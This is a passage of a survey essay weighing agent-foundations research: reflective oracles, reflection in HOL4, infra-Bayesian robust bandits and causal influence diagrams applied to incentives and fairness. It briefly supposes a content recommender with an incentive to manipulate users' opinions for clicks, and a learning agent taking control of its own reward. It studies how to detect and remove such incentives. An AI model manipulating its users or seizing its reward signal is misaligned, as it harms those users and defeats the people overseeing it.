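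Reflective oracles contribute much more to repeated games than to one-shot games. In one-shot games they add an explanation but no new prediction, since Nash had already proved that equilibria exist. In repeated games they provided a nontrivial class with a grain of truth, and according to Wyeth and colleagues, it took 22 years after Kalai and Lehrer's paper for anyone to find one. The problem came from outside agent foundations, and economists had published serious impossibility results about it. Reflective oracles therefore have a good claim to have solved an outside problem, though the solution came from agent foundations researchers and game theorists have not yet adopted it.

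### Reflection in HOL

The second result concerns a reasoner's trust in proofs rather than predictions. By Löb's theorem, a proof system can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. This is a problem for an agent that wants to build a successor that acts on anything it proves in the same system.

In "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (2015), Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a partial remedy in HOL4, a proof assistant based on higher-order logic. They assume that a large cardinal exists, a set so big that the usual axioms can't prove there is one. This lets them construct, inside the logic, a model of the logic in which everything it proves is true. To conclude that a particular sentence φ is true, they must also show that φ means the same thing inside the model as outside it, and their software generates a proof of this for each φ. This gives them a theorem that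 if φ is provable, then φ holds.

This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the stronger system proves the soundness only of the weaker one, which lacks the extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar also describe an extension for verifying systems that can replace themselves, which assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals.

A general theorem prover could use such a principle to accept the output of a verified proof-finding program without replaying every step. Theorem-proving researchers had discussed the idea for decades. John Harrison surveyed it in 1995 and doubted that anyone had shown a practical need for it. In 2006 he used a stronger axiom to prove the consistency of the logic behind HOL Light, a related prover. Fallenstein and Kumar's contribution was to automate the step from a statement's truth in the model to the statement itself.

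Kumar was already an expert on HOL, so the collaboration connected alignment research with theorem proving. But he was an author of the tool rather than an independent user, and there is little sign that other HOL4 users have adopted it. The tool addresses a problem that outsiders had posed, but because it has no known independent application, it is better evidence of technical skill than of fruitfulness.

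## Infra-Bayesian learning theory and robust bandits

Reflective oracles deal with realizability by making the hypothesis class large enough to contain the truth. Infra-Bayesianism instead lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world, so a hypothesis can be true even if the whole world is too complicated for the agent to model.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesian learning theory in a series of forum posts that began in August 2020. It is part of a research program Kosoy published in 2018, which applies learning theory (the mathematics of how well a learner can do with limited data) to alignment. Its original purpose was to prove learning guarantees for an agent, like Emmy in *Embedded Agency*, whose world is too large for any of its hypotheses to describe fully.

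*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of predicting how a car will move. Physics limits the car's acceleration, but an observer may not trust any assumption about what the driver will do. A useful hypothesis could list the motions that physics allows without assigning probabilities to the driver's choices.

### Sets of probabilities

Infra-Bayesianism represents this kind of partial knowledge with credal sets. A credal set is a nonempty set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its boundary) and convex (it contains every mixture of any two of its members). *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7.

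An agent with a credal set Ψ values a reward *f* by its worst-case expectation:

E_Ψ[*f*] = the minimum of E_μ[*f*] over all distributions μ in Ψ.

A ticket that pays $1 on heads is therefore worth 28 cents, and one that pays $1 on tails is worth 30 cents. Together the tickets are worth $1, because one of them must pay. With an ordinary probability, their separate values would add up to $1, so the missing 42 cents measure how much the agent doesn't know. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to ordinary expected value.

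These ideas are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1974 that a rational person's beliefs can be a set of probability functions, and Peter Walley developed a general theory of imprecise probability in 1991. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler showed in 1989 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain natural axioms acts as if maximizing worst-case expected utility over a set of distributions.

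Operations researchers had also extended the idea to sequences of decisions. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui published theories of robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts in a state and an adversary picks the probabilities of the next state from a set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025), Appel and Kosoy observe that most research on learning in such processes assumes that the set is a ball around a known center and that the learner trains in a simulation of the center. They wanted a learner that can learn directly from the real world, without a simulation.

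### An update rule that preserves plans

Credal sets cause trouble when an agent learns something. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion, as in Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. Someone draws a ball and tells you whether it is yellow. If it is, you get $1. Otherwise, you bet on red or black and get $1 if you are right.

Before the draw, you plan to bet on black. That plan is worth 2/3 of a dollar, because you win on all 60 of the black and yellow balls. Planning to bet on red is worth only 1/3 of a dollar, because there may be no yellow balls.

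Now you hear that the ball isn't yellow. The obvious update is to condition every distribution in the set on this fact. The urn may contain no black balls, so in the worst case a bet on black is now worth nothing, while a bet on red is still worth 1/3. You switch to red and abandon your plan, although you had allowed for this news when you made it.

The infra-Bayesian rule prevents the switch by keeping a record of what the excluded outcomes would have paid. The agent stores each distribution as a pair (*m*, *b*). Here *m* gives weights to the outcomes that are still possible, and these weights may add up to less than 1. The offset *b* is a fixed amount of reward. As Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, state the rule, when the agent observes an event L it makes these changes:

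1. It restricts *m* to the outcomes in L.
2. It adds to *b* the expected reward from the outcomes outside L.
3. It rescales the whole set so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1.

In the urn, let *p* be the probability of black. After the news, the pair for *p* has weight 1/3 on red, weight *p* on black and an offset of 2/3 − *p*. The offset is the dollar for yellow times the probability of yellow. The set needs no rescaling here. A bet on red is worth 1/3 + 2/3 − *p*, or 1 − *p*, which is 1/3 at worst. A bet on black is worth *p* + 2/3 − *p*, which is always 2/3.

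| Worst-case value | Before the draw | After ordinary conditioning | After the infra-Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Bet on black | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The drawback of consistency is that your choice now depends on what would have happened with a yellow ball, even though you know the ball isn't yellow. If yellow had paid nothing, you would bet on red under the same rule. Someone who thinks that only outcomes that are still possible should affect a decision will reject this.

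Kosoy has acknowledged that an equivalent rule was already in the literature. Gilboa and Schmeidler studied rules of this kind in "Updating ambiguous beliefs" (1993). Their agent compares two actions after an event by imagining a fixed outcome in the cases the event excludes, which amounts to the same calculation. Imprecise probability has no standard update rule, as *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* (2025) points out, and different rules suit different kinds of credal set. Kosoy and Appel's main contribution was therefore to ask what an agent with such beliefs could learn.

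### The robust bandit game

They have answered that question most fully for bandit problems. In each round, a learner chooses one of several options, called arms, and sees only what that arm produces. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) replaces each arm's probability distribution with a credal set. Later papers call these problems robust bandits.

Before play starts, an adversary picks a true hypothesis from a class the learner knows. The hypothesis assigns a credal set of outcomes to each arm, and the learner doesn't know which hypothesis it is. Each of the T rounds then goes as follows:

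1. The learner pulls an arm.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from that arm's credal set.
3. The learner sees an outcome drawn from this distribution and collects the reward that a known formula assigns to it.

The adversary can change its choice from round to round and react to everything that has happened so far. The value of an arm is its worst-case expected reward. Let V be the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis. The learner's regret is

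T · V − the learner's expected total reward.

Suppose that under the true hypothesis, arm 1 has a mean reward between 0.4 and 0.9, and arm 2 between 0.5 and 0.6. The arms' values are the lower ends of these ranges, 0.4 and 0.5, so the benchmark is 0.5 a round. A learner that earns 0.55 a round for 1,000 rounds collects 550 points against a benchmark of 500, so its regret is −50.

The definition of regret excludes any reward above what the true hypothesis guaranteed, which was no more than 0.4 on arm 1. Negative regret may therefore seem too generous, because the learner missed 350 points if the adversary would have given 0.9 on arm 1 in every round.

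The benchmark becomes stricter if the class contains more precise hypotheses. Suppose it also includes the hypothesis that arm 1 always has a mean of 0.9. An adversary that always gives a reward of 0.9 on arm 1 is consistent with both hypotheses, so both are true. Low regret against the second requires earning almost 0.9 a round. Appel and Kosoy note that a learner with low regret against every hypothesis in a class will therefore take advantage of a friendly environment, as far as the class can describe it.

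The learner also doesn't have to find out which hypothesis is true. Suppose it is unsure whether the two ranges above belong to arms 1 and 2 or the other way round. The benchmark is 0.5 in either case. The learner can start with arm 2 and stay there as long as its average reward doesn't fall below 0.5. If the average settles at 0.42, the learner can rule out the original arrangement and move to arm 1. If the average never falls below 0.5, the learner may never discover the true arrangement, but it still earns at least the benchmark.

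### Where older algorithms are enough

An existing algorithm can handle the two-armed example. In an adversarial bandit problem, an opponent sets the rewards however it likes, and the learner's total is compared with what the best single arm would have earned. Over T rounds, Exp3, an algorithm from 2002, falls short of that arm by an amount that grows roughly like √T. In the example, always pulling arm 2 would earn at least 500 points on average whatever the adversary did, so a learner that almost matches the best single arm must earn close to 500 or more. Kosoy and Pathak say that any robust bandit with finitely many arms reduces to an adversarial one in this way.

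The new theory matters when there are infinitely many arms, such as when each arm is a setting of several dials. Exp3's guarantee worsens as the number of arms grows. Other adversarial methods can handle infinitely many arms, but only if the reward in each round is a linear function of the arm. An arm's worst-case value is a minimum over a set, so it usually isn't linear.

### Regret bounds and their conditions

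Kosoy wrote *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* as a master's thesis at the Hebrew University, under the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published a later version of the paper in 2025. Its algorithm extends UCB, a classic method that gives each arm an optimistic estimate and pulls the arm with the highest one. The learner then either does well or gains information that lowers the estimate. For hypothesis classes loosely similar to linear bandits, where expected reward is a linear function of the arm's features, regret over T rounds grows like √T. No learner can improve on that rate in general, because robust linear bandits include ordinary linear bandits as a special case.

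Hypotheses in this setting use equations to link the average outcome to the arm. The equations may determine some aspects of the outcome and leave others to the adversary. A tiny error in the equations can considerably change the adversary's options, and with them the worst-case reward. Suppose the average outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, and a hypothesis confines it to a horizontal line. If the line passes 0.995 above the center, the part inside the disc extends about 0.1 to either side. Raising the line by another 0.005 shrinks that part to a single point. To avoid such sensitivity, the theory requires the solution sets to stay a minimum amount away from just touching the edge of the set of possible average outcomes, and the regret bound worsens as that minimum shrinks.

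Appel and Kosoy presented a more general theory at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) in 2025. It extends the decision-estimation coefficient, which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary bandits and reinforcement learning. The coefficient measures how much reward a learner must risk because the hypotheses it can't yet tell apart favor different actions.

Indistinguishability is asymmetric for credal sets. An arm whose mean is always 0.55 fits the hypothesis "between 0.5 and 0.6" perfectly, but an arm whose mean varies across that range doesn't fit the hypothesis "exactly 0.55". Appel and Kosoy therefore use a distance that is zero in the first case and positive in the second. To estimate what the adversary is doing, their algorithm imitates a prediction market, an approach logical induction also uses.

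The upper and lower bounds on regret don't match, but they are close enough to determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1. The theory also yields better rates in two previously studied cases. For robust linear bandits, the regret bound is now proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than its square.

The other case is reinforcement learning with finitely many states, where an adversary influences how the state changes. Researchers interested in multi-agent learning had already studied this problem and had a regret bound of about H²(SAT²)^(1/3) for T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions. The new bound is about H√(S³AT). With 10 states, 4 actions and a million episodes of 10 steps, the old bound is about 3.4 million and the new one about 630,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, Appel and Kosoy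 say their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

The same earlier work showed that a learner who tries to match the best policy in hindsight can suffer regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode. This is a good reason to measure regret against the worst case, a more modest benchmark that avoids the problem.

### A fast learner, and the problems just beyond it

Until October 2026, it was an open question whether a computer could run such a learner in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak then found a special case in which the running time is polynomial and regret is still about √T. The set of arms and the set of outcomes must each form a Euclidean ball, the reward must be linear, and the hypotheses must consist of linear equations that meet the geometric condition above.

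The learner maintains an ellipsoid of expected combinations of arms and average outcomes. It scores each arm by the lowest value, over all possible outcomes, of the reward plus a penalty λ*d*, where *d* measures how far the outcome lies outside those expected for that arm. It then pulls the highest-scoring arm repeatedly, computing *d* for the average outcome of the *n* pulls so far. When *n* · *d* reaches 1, it enlarges the ellipsoid to account for those outcomes and chooses an arm again.

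Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a fixed factor, so the learner makes only about log T of them. The regret between two enlargements is about λ, plus about 1/λ for every round. Over the whole game, this adds up to roughly

λ log T + T/λ.

Setting λ to √T makes both terms about √T, apart from the logarithm. Finding the arm with the highest score is still difficult, because the score is itself the result of a minimization. Kosoy and Pathak rewrite the search as a single maximization, which a 2016 algorithm by Daniel Bienstock can solve quickly to high accuracy.

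A simpler version of the learner pulls each arm for a fixed number of rounds, and its regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3). Kosoy and Pathak report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the rate to √T. For a million rounds, this reduces the main term from 10,000 to 1,000.

Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, so no fast general algorithm for it is known. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), if the arms form a general polytope, or if the equations include one more kind of product between variables. In all three cases, finding the best arm is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard.

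The result for simplexes is the most discouraging because probabilities over a finite list of outcomes naturally form a simplex, so the fast learner doesn't cover many of the simplest credal sets. The learner proves that efficient learning of this kind is possible, but it is still far from a general method.

### Predictions with several right answers

*Ambiguous Online Learning*, accepted to COLT 2026, removes probabilities. A hypothesis assigns to each situation *x* a set *h*(*x*) of labels that may occur. One of Kosoy's examples is a messaging app that learns which emojis to offer at a given point in a conversation. The learner predicts a set of labels and then sees one label that occurs. Its prediction is correct if it contains that label and no label that the true hypothesis excludes. An app that offered every emoji would never omit the right one, but it would keep making the mistake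 of including emojis that the true hypothesis excludes.

In the standard theory of learning from a sequence of examples, the number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that in ambiguous learning the number can also grow roughly like √N. The theorem assumes that the set of labels is finite and that the true hypothesis is in the class.

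The learner can also learn much less than usual from each mistake. In standard learning, 1,024 hypotheses never require more than 10 mistakes, because the learner can arrange for each mistake to eliminate at least half of the hypotheses that remain. But suppose one of 1,024 positions in a file always holds a 1, and the others can hold 0 or 1. A 0 at some position rules out only that position, and a 1 rules out nothing, so an adversary can force 1,023 mistakes.

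Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, study a similar problem, but their motivation is language generation, where a prompt has many acceptable and many unacceptable replies. Their hypotheses also assign a set of labels to each situation, but the learner offers only one label and succeeds if it belongs to the set.

The learner may receive one of three kinds of feedback: one correct label, one correct label and whether its own was acceptable, or the full set of correct labels. Without realizability, these produce very different results. In one example there are three labels, and each of three hypotheses accepts a different pair. A learner that sees only one correct label can have regret of at least T/9 after T rounds, or 1,000 after 9,000 rounds. If it sees the full set, it can keep its regret below 1.6 for any number of rounds.

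Kosoy's paper appeared in June 2025, and Pour and colleagues' paper followed in February 2026. Pour and colleagues don't cite Kosoy, even in a June 2026 revision. They build on work by Vinod Raman and colleagues from 2024 and by Nirmit Joshi and colleagues from 2025.

Kosoy and Pathak cite Pour and colleagues' framework and describe it as exactly what robust bandits model, in another setting, but the resemblance is a little looser. The adversary's choice in a robust bandit directly affects the learner's reward, whereas in Pour and colleagues' realizable setting, the adversary chooses which correct label to reveal, which doesn't affect whether the learner's answer was right.

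Nothing suggests that one group influenced the other, so they appear to have arrived at hypotheses with several permitted answers independently and with unrelated motives. This supports the idea that such hypotheses are a natural object of study, but it also suggests that learning theorists would have developed them without agent foundations.

### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues reported what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. When they gave it a belief set with one member as a check, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent in four two-armed bandits.

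Aryal and colleagues then gave the infra-Bayesian agent two arms that pay 1 point with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. The process that sets these probabilities is unknown and may work against the agent. The agent always pulls arm 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if arm 1 repeatedly pays more. Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some chose arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2, so the experiment shows only that the choice of prior matters.

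In their version of Newcomb's problem, one box always contains $1, and the second contains $10 if a predictor expects the agent to take only that box. Taking only the second box is the better policy when the predictor is more than 55% accurate, and the agent behaves accordingly. It already knows the payoffs and the accuracy, so this tests its decision rule but not its learning.

The most informative experiment includes a trap. One arm pays 1 point with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of costing 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent uses ordinary probabilities for which arm pays better, but considers the worst case for whether the world is risky. The table shows the results for agents that always choose the arm that currently looks best:

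| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Rate of catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that is badly wrong about the risk, and exactly as well as one that is right. If the world is usually safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret is about 100 times the Bayesian's. These figures are consistent with runs of about 100 rounds and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm. If those settings are right, the infra-Bayesian agent pulls the worse arm almost every time in a safe world and loses 0.4 points per round.

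The Bayesian would have needed little caution to avoid the trap. In a risky world, a pull of the trapped arm loses 10 points on average. The arm with the higher reward has an advantage of 0.4 points, so a Bayesian who knew which arm that was would avoid it if he put the chance of a risky world above about 4%. The Bayesian in the comparison put that chance at 1% when it was actually 99%. The experiment illustrates what worst-case reasoning does, but it is weak evidence that an agent needs infra-Bayesianism to be safe.

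### Outside recognition and outside use

Two papers at COLT and one in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* are unusual for agent foundations, because these are mainstream venues whose reviewers have no particular reason to favor alignment research. The introductions to the two COLT papers discuss robots, self-driving cars, stock trading and data compression, and don't mention alignment. But Kosoy and Pathak begin with the danger of a superintelligence whose goals conflict with ours. Their funders were Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

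Acceptance shows that learning theorists consider the problems interesting and the proofs sound, but not that they have taken up the formalism. One or more of Kosoy, Appel and Pathak wrote each of these papers, and all three belong to the same small organization, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory.

The papers also rely more on credal sets than on the parts specific to infra-Bayesianism. In a robust bandit, the true hypothesis gives an arm the same credal set in every round, so the benchmark doesn't need the update rule with its offsets. Aryal and colleagues do use that rule in their agent. They come from more than a dozen institutions and seem to be independent of Kosoy and Appel, but they wrote the paper in a mentoring program for AI safety research and present it as a contribution to that field.

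Abbas Edalat is a possible outside user. In April 2026, he, Pietro Di Gianantonio and Amin Farjudian published a theory of credal sets that uses domain theory, a branch of mathematics that computer scientists developed to study approximation. Aryal and colleagues cite it as work on imprecise probability and don't connect it with the origins of infra-Bayesianism. Credal sets were a standard subject decades before 2020, so the topic alone doesn't suggest a debt to Kosoy and Appel, and the paper doesn't count as an outside use here. No clearer case of an independent user outside alignment has been found.

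The formalism's whole purpose was to provide learning guarantees, so its use in learning theory was expected. It handles some problems that older tools could not, mainly those with infinitely many arms, but Exp3 already covers the finite case, and the basic concepts come from Levi, Walley, Gilboa and Schmeidler. People outside agent foundations had also posed some of the problems. The clearest example is reinforcement learning against an adversary, where Appel and Kosoy improved a regret bound published by researchers interested in multi-agent learning.

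## Causal influence diagrams in fairness and incentive analysis

The sets of probabilities used in infra-Bayesianism come from philosophy and economics. The work on causal influence diagrams draws even more on other fields, where researchers had developed nearly all the components before alignment researchers combined them.

Ronald Howard defined the value of information in 1966. In 1984 he and James Matheson described influence diagrams, which are graphs that show what a person can decide, what they know and what they want. Decision analysts used the diagrams to help people choose well. In the mid-1990s David Heckerman and Ross Shachter proposed combining them with causal models, and Philip Dawid sketched a closer combination in 2002. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to games in 2003.

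In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind instead used influence diagrams to try to predict what a machine trained on some objective would have reason to observe or influence. They required every arrow in the diagram to stand for causal influence.

Whether this work belongs to agent foundations is open to dispute. It consists of theorems about ideal agents and is meant to make AI safe. But machine learning researchers wrote most of it, and their examples are ordinary systems such as classifiers and recommenders. Their agent also resembles Alexei more than Emmy in *Embedded Agency*, because it chooses its policy from outside a human-drawn diagram. Anyone who reserves the name for the problems of embedded agents like Emmy would exclude this work, which is the field's best link to fairness research.

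### Four properties and their criteria

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node:

- A *decision node* is something the agent chooses. Arrows into it come from the variables the agent can observe first.
- A *utility node* is a number. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of these numbers.
- A *chance node* is any other variable.

A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from the observations, and an optimal policy maximizes expected utility. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its direct causes and some independent noise. We can then work out what would have happened to a particular person by keeping the noise the same, changing one variable and recomputing the rest.

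They study diagrams with a single decision D, and define four properties that another variable X may have:

- *Value of information*: the agent can achieve more expected utility if it observes X before deciding than if it doesn't.
- *Response incentive*: under every optimal policy, some intervention on X would change the decision.
- *Value of control*: the agent could achieve more if it also chose how X depends on its direct causes.
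- *Instrumental control incentive*: the agent's decision affects utility by way of X. More exactly, under every optimal policy, expected utility would change if X behaved as though the agent had made some other decision while everything else followed the actual one.

We can check for each property on the graph. An observation is *requisite* if it is d-connected to a utility node downstream of D, given D and all the other observations. An optimal agent can ignore observations that aren't requisite, so we delete their arrows into D to get the reduced diagram. A directed path follows the arrows from start to end.

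| Property of X | Graphical criterion |
|---|---|
| Value of information | X isn't downstream of D, and would be requisite if we added an arrow from X to D |
| Response incentive | The reduced diagram has a directed path from X to D |
| Value of control | The reduced diagram has a directed path from X to a utility node |
| Instrumental control incentive | The diagram has a directed path from D through X to a utility node |

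Everitt and colleagues prove that all four criteria are sound and complete. Soundness means that if X fails the criterion, X lacks the property in every model with that graph, whatever the probabilities and utilities. Completeness means that if X passes, at least one model with that graph has the property, so a sharper criterion would need more information than the graph contains. The criteria can therefore rule out an incentive but can't show that a particular system has it.

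### A grade predictor, from diagram to verdict

Everitt and colleagues give the example of a university that predicts applicants' grades to decide whom to admit. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the quality of education, and education affects the grade. The example assumes that gender affects none of these. The decision is the predicted grade, and the utility is the prediction's accuracy.

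To see which attributes an optimal predictor will respond to, we follow three steps:

1. *Test the observation of gender.* Gender's only arrow goes to the prediction. Given the prediction and the school, no open path leads from gender to accuracy, so gender isn't requisite. We delete its arrow.
2. *Test the observation of high school.* The path from school through education and grade to accuracy is open, so school is requisite and its arrow stays.
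3. *Look for directed paths to the prediction.* Race still has one, through high school. Gender has none.

The diagram therefore admits a response incentive on race but not on gender.

Suppose half the students went to school A, where grades average 70, and half went to school B, where they average 60. If the university measures accuracy by squared error, the only optimal predictor predicts a grade of 70 for everyone from A and 60 for everyone from B. Some applicant from B would have gone to A if their race had been different, and their predicted grade would then have been 70.

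Matt Kusner and colleagues defined counterfactual fairness in 2017. A policy is counterfactually fair if changing a person's sensitive attribute, given everything observed about them, would leave the probability of each decision the same. Everitt and colleagues prove that in any single-decision model, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute exactly when there is a response incentive on that attribute.

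This theorem isn't very surprising, because the two definitions are so similar, but it is useful when combined with the graphical criterion for response incentives. Under Kusner and colleagues' graphical test, a decision can be unfair only if the attribute is upstream of it. In the university's original diagram, that test flags gender as well as race, because a predictor could use gender even though this wouldn't make it more accurate. The response incentive criterion shows where optimizing for accuracy can push the predictor toward unfairness.

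The university can remove the incentive by hiding the applicant's school. With the numbers above, the best prediction is then 65 for everyone, which raises the average squared error by 25. Race now has value of information, so if the predictor gained access to something correlated with race, it would have an incentive to use it. These conclusions also depend on the diagram being correct. If gender did affect education, the diagram would need another arrow, and the predictor might have a response incentive on gender too.

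### Control, side effects and labels

A content recommender illustrates the instrumental control incentive. It chooses posts to maximize clicks, the posts can change the user's opinions, and the new opinions affect the clicks. The diagram therefore has a directed path from the decision through the changed opinions to the utility, and the recommender may have an incentive to manipulate the user. The user's original opinions have value of control, since different opinions could bring more clicks, but the recommender's choice can't affect them.

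Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. This removes the path from the recommender's choice of posts to its reward through the user's opinions. In practice, this works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on if earlier posts had not influenced them.

This concept of incentive deliberately excludes side effects. If every optimal policy changes the user's opinions but the changes don't affect the recommender's utility, there is no instrumental control incentive. That distinction matters little to the user, whose opinions have changed either way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of an incentive to influence people, partly because it would be more cautious.

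All the criteria also assume that somebody has labeled the nodes correctly. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes an experimental test to identify which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and illustrates it with a mouse that looks for cheese on a grid. The mouse's movement counts as a decision because it changes when we change where the cheese tends to be and give the mouse time to adapt. If its movements no longer had any effect, the mouse would have no reason to adapt. The procedure provably finds the right labels if the agents always play optimally, the experimenter can alter every mechanism in the system and some further assumptions hold. Without these assumptions, it can label something a decision that isn't one.

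### Fairness in the founding paper

The 2019 paper's abstract mentions a classifier that shouldn't use a job applicant's ethnicity and a learning agent that shouldn't take control of its own reward. The paper's detailed fairness example is the well-known dispute over Berkeley admissions, which Peter Bickel and colleagues analyzed in 1975. The university had admitted a higher proportion of men than women, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Judea Pearl argued that this wasn't discrimination, because gender affected admission only through the choice of department.

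Everitt and colleagues imagined two universities that consider only an applicant's choice of department. One wants the right number of students in each department, while the other wants fewer women and lowers admission rates in the departments women prefer. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university could benefit from knowing an applicant's gender. Everitt and colleagues proposed this value of information as a sign of discriminatory treatment.

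In the grade example, race has no value of information once the predictor knows the high school, yet every optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair with respect to race. A test based on value of information therefore misses this unfairness. Everitt and colleagues pointed out the mismatch in 2021 and based their fairness theorem on response incentives instead.

### How fair labels yield unfair predictions

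In *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) took the method further into fairness research by asking when a trained predictor adds unfairness that wasn't in its training labels. Their basic measure is the gap between two groups' average outcomes. The *introduced total variation* is the size of this gap in the predictions minus its size in the labels, so a positive value means the predictor has widened the gap.

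In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test from their degree, which is either mathematics or statistics. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. Mathematics was studied by 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the actual pass rates of men and women differ by only 1.2 percentage points. A model that must predict pass or fail and maximizes accuracy predicts that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. The gap between men and women grows to 60 points, so the introduced total variation is 58.8 points. A model that minimizes squared error would predict 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and introduce none.

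Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph allows all optimal predictors to widen the gap if and only if some requisite feature is d-connected to the sensitive attribute. This condition is easy to meet. For squared error and other losses under which the best prediction is the expected label, widening the gap also requires that the predictor lack the attribute as an input and that the attribute have value of information.

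These conditions hold in another example, where a model uses an entrance test to predict who will pass the final test of a music course. Men and women have the same aptitude and pass the final test equally often, so the labels are fair. Half of each group have high aptitude, and 95% of these pass the final test, compared with 5% of the others. But the entrance test is biased. Every talented man passes it, but only 90% of talented women do. Untalented people of either gender pass it 5% of the time. These rates give the following optimal predictions under squared error:

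| Applicant | Model without gender | Model with gender |
|---|---|---|
| Man who passed the entrance test | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Woman who passed | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Man who failed | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Woman who failed | 0.095 | 0.136 |
| Average for men | 0.520 | 0.500 |
| Average for women | 0.480 | 0.500 |

Without gender as an input, the model can't adjust for the fact that a woman's failure on the entrance test means less than a man's, so it gives women lower predictions on average. Adding gender removes the gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that adding the sensitive attribute always removes such a gap for losses of this kind. Kusner and colleagues, and later Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac, had observed something similar for linear models, and the theorem extends it to nonlinear ones. The theorem is a good argument against the idea that hiding a sensitive attribute makes a model fair.

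Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy has drawbacks. A talented woman who passed the entrance test now gets a slightly lower prediction because she is a woman. Developers may also have legal reasons to leave gender out. If the university admits everyone whose prediction is above 0.5, it returns to all-or-nothing decisions, which can widen the gap again.

A version of the measure also applies to particular causal paths. Suppose human reviewers value mathematics and statistics degrees equally, at 5 points, but add 1 point for men and subtract 1 for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model that sees only the degree learns to score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4. The overall gap between men and women falls from 2 points to 0.72, so the model looks fairer than the reviewers. But the whole remaining gap runs through the choice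 of degree, which had no effect on the reviewers' scores. An auditor who had approved degree as a fair criterion would miss this.

The criteria apply only to optimal predictors, and a real model may be far from optimal. They also show only that a gap is possible. Ashurst and colleagues generated 1,000 random models that met the general criterion, and only 20% introduced a gap of more than 0.01 when the predictor had to give a definite answer. For the stricter criterion and better-behaved losses, the figure was 16%. They describe this as a large proportion of the time, but it means that most graphs that fail the audit would be false alarms. They also warn that comparing groups can hide unfairness to individuals, and that group membership is difficult to define.

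### Causal games

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) extended causal influence diagrams to games with several agents. Koller and Milch's diagrams could already represent such games and help find their equilibria, but they supported only predictions. The paper added interventions and counterfactuals.

Interventions are more complicated in a game because players may adapt to them. For example, applicants stop studying for an entrance test if the university announces that it will ignore the results, but study as before if it ignores them secretly. To distinguish these cases, Hammond and colleagues add a node for each player's decision rule and for the probabilities governing each chance variable. An announced change affects these extra nodes before players choose their rules, while a secret change affects only what happens afterwards. Hammond and colleagues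 also give a sound and complete criterion for finding which of these nodes matter to a player who makes a best response to the others.

A game may have several equilibria, so a causal question about it may have several answers. One can instead ask whether an intervention would raise a player's expected payoff in every Nash equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues also show that their diagrams often contain more subgames, the parts of a game that players can analyze separately, than the usual game tree. Analysts can therefore rule out more equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out.

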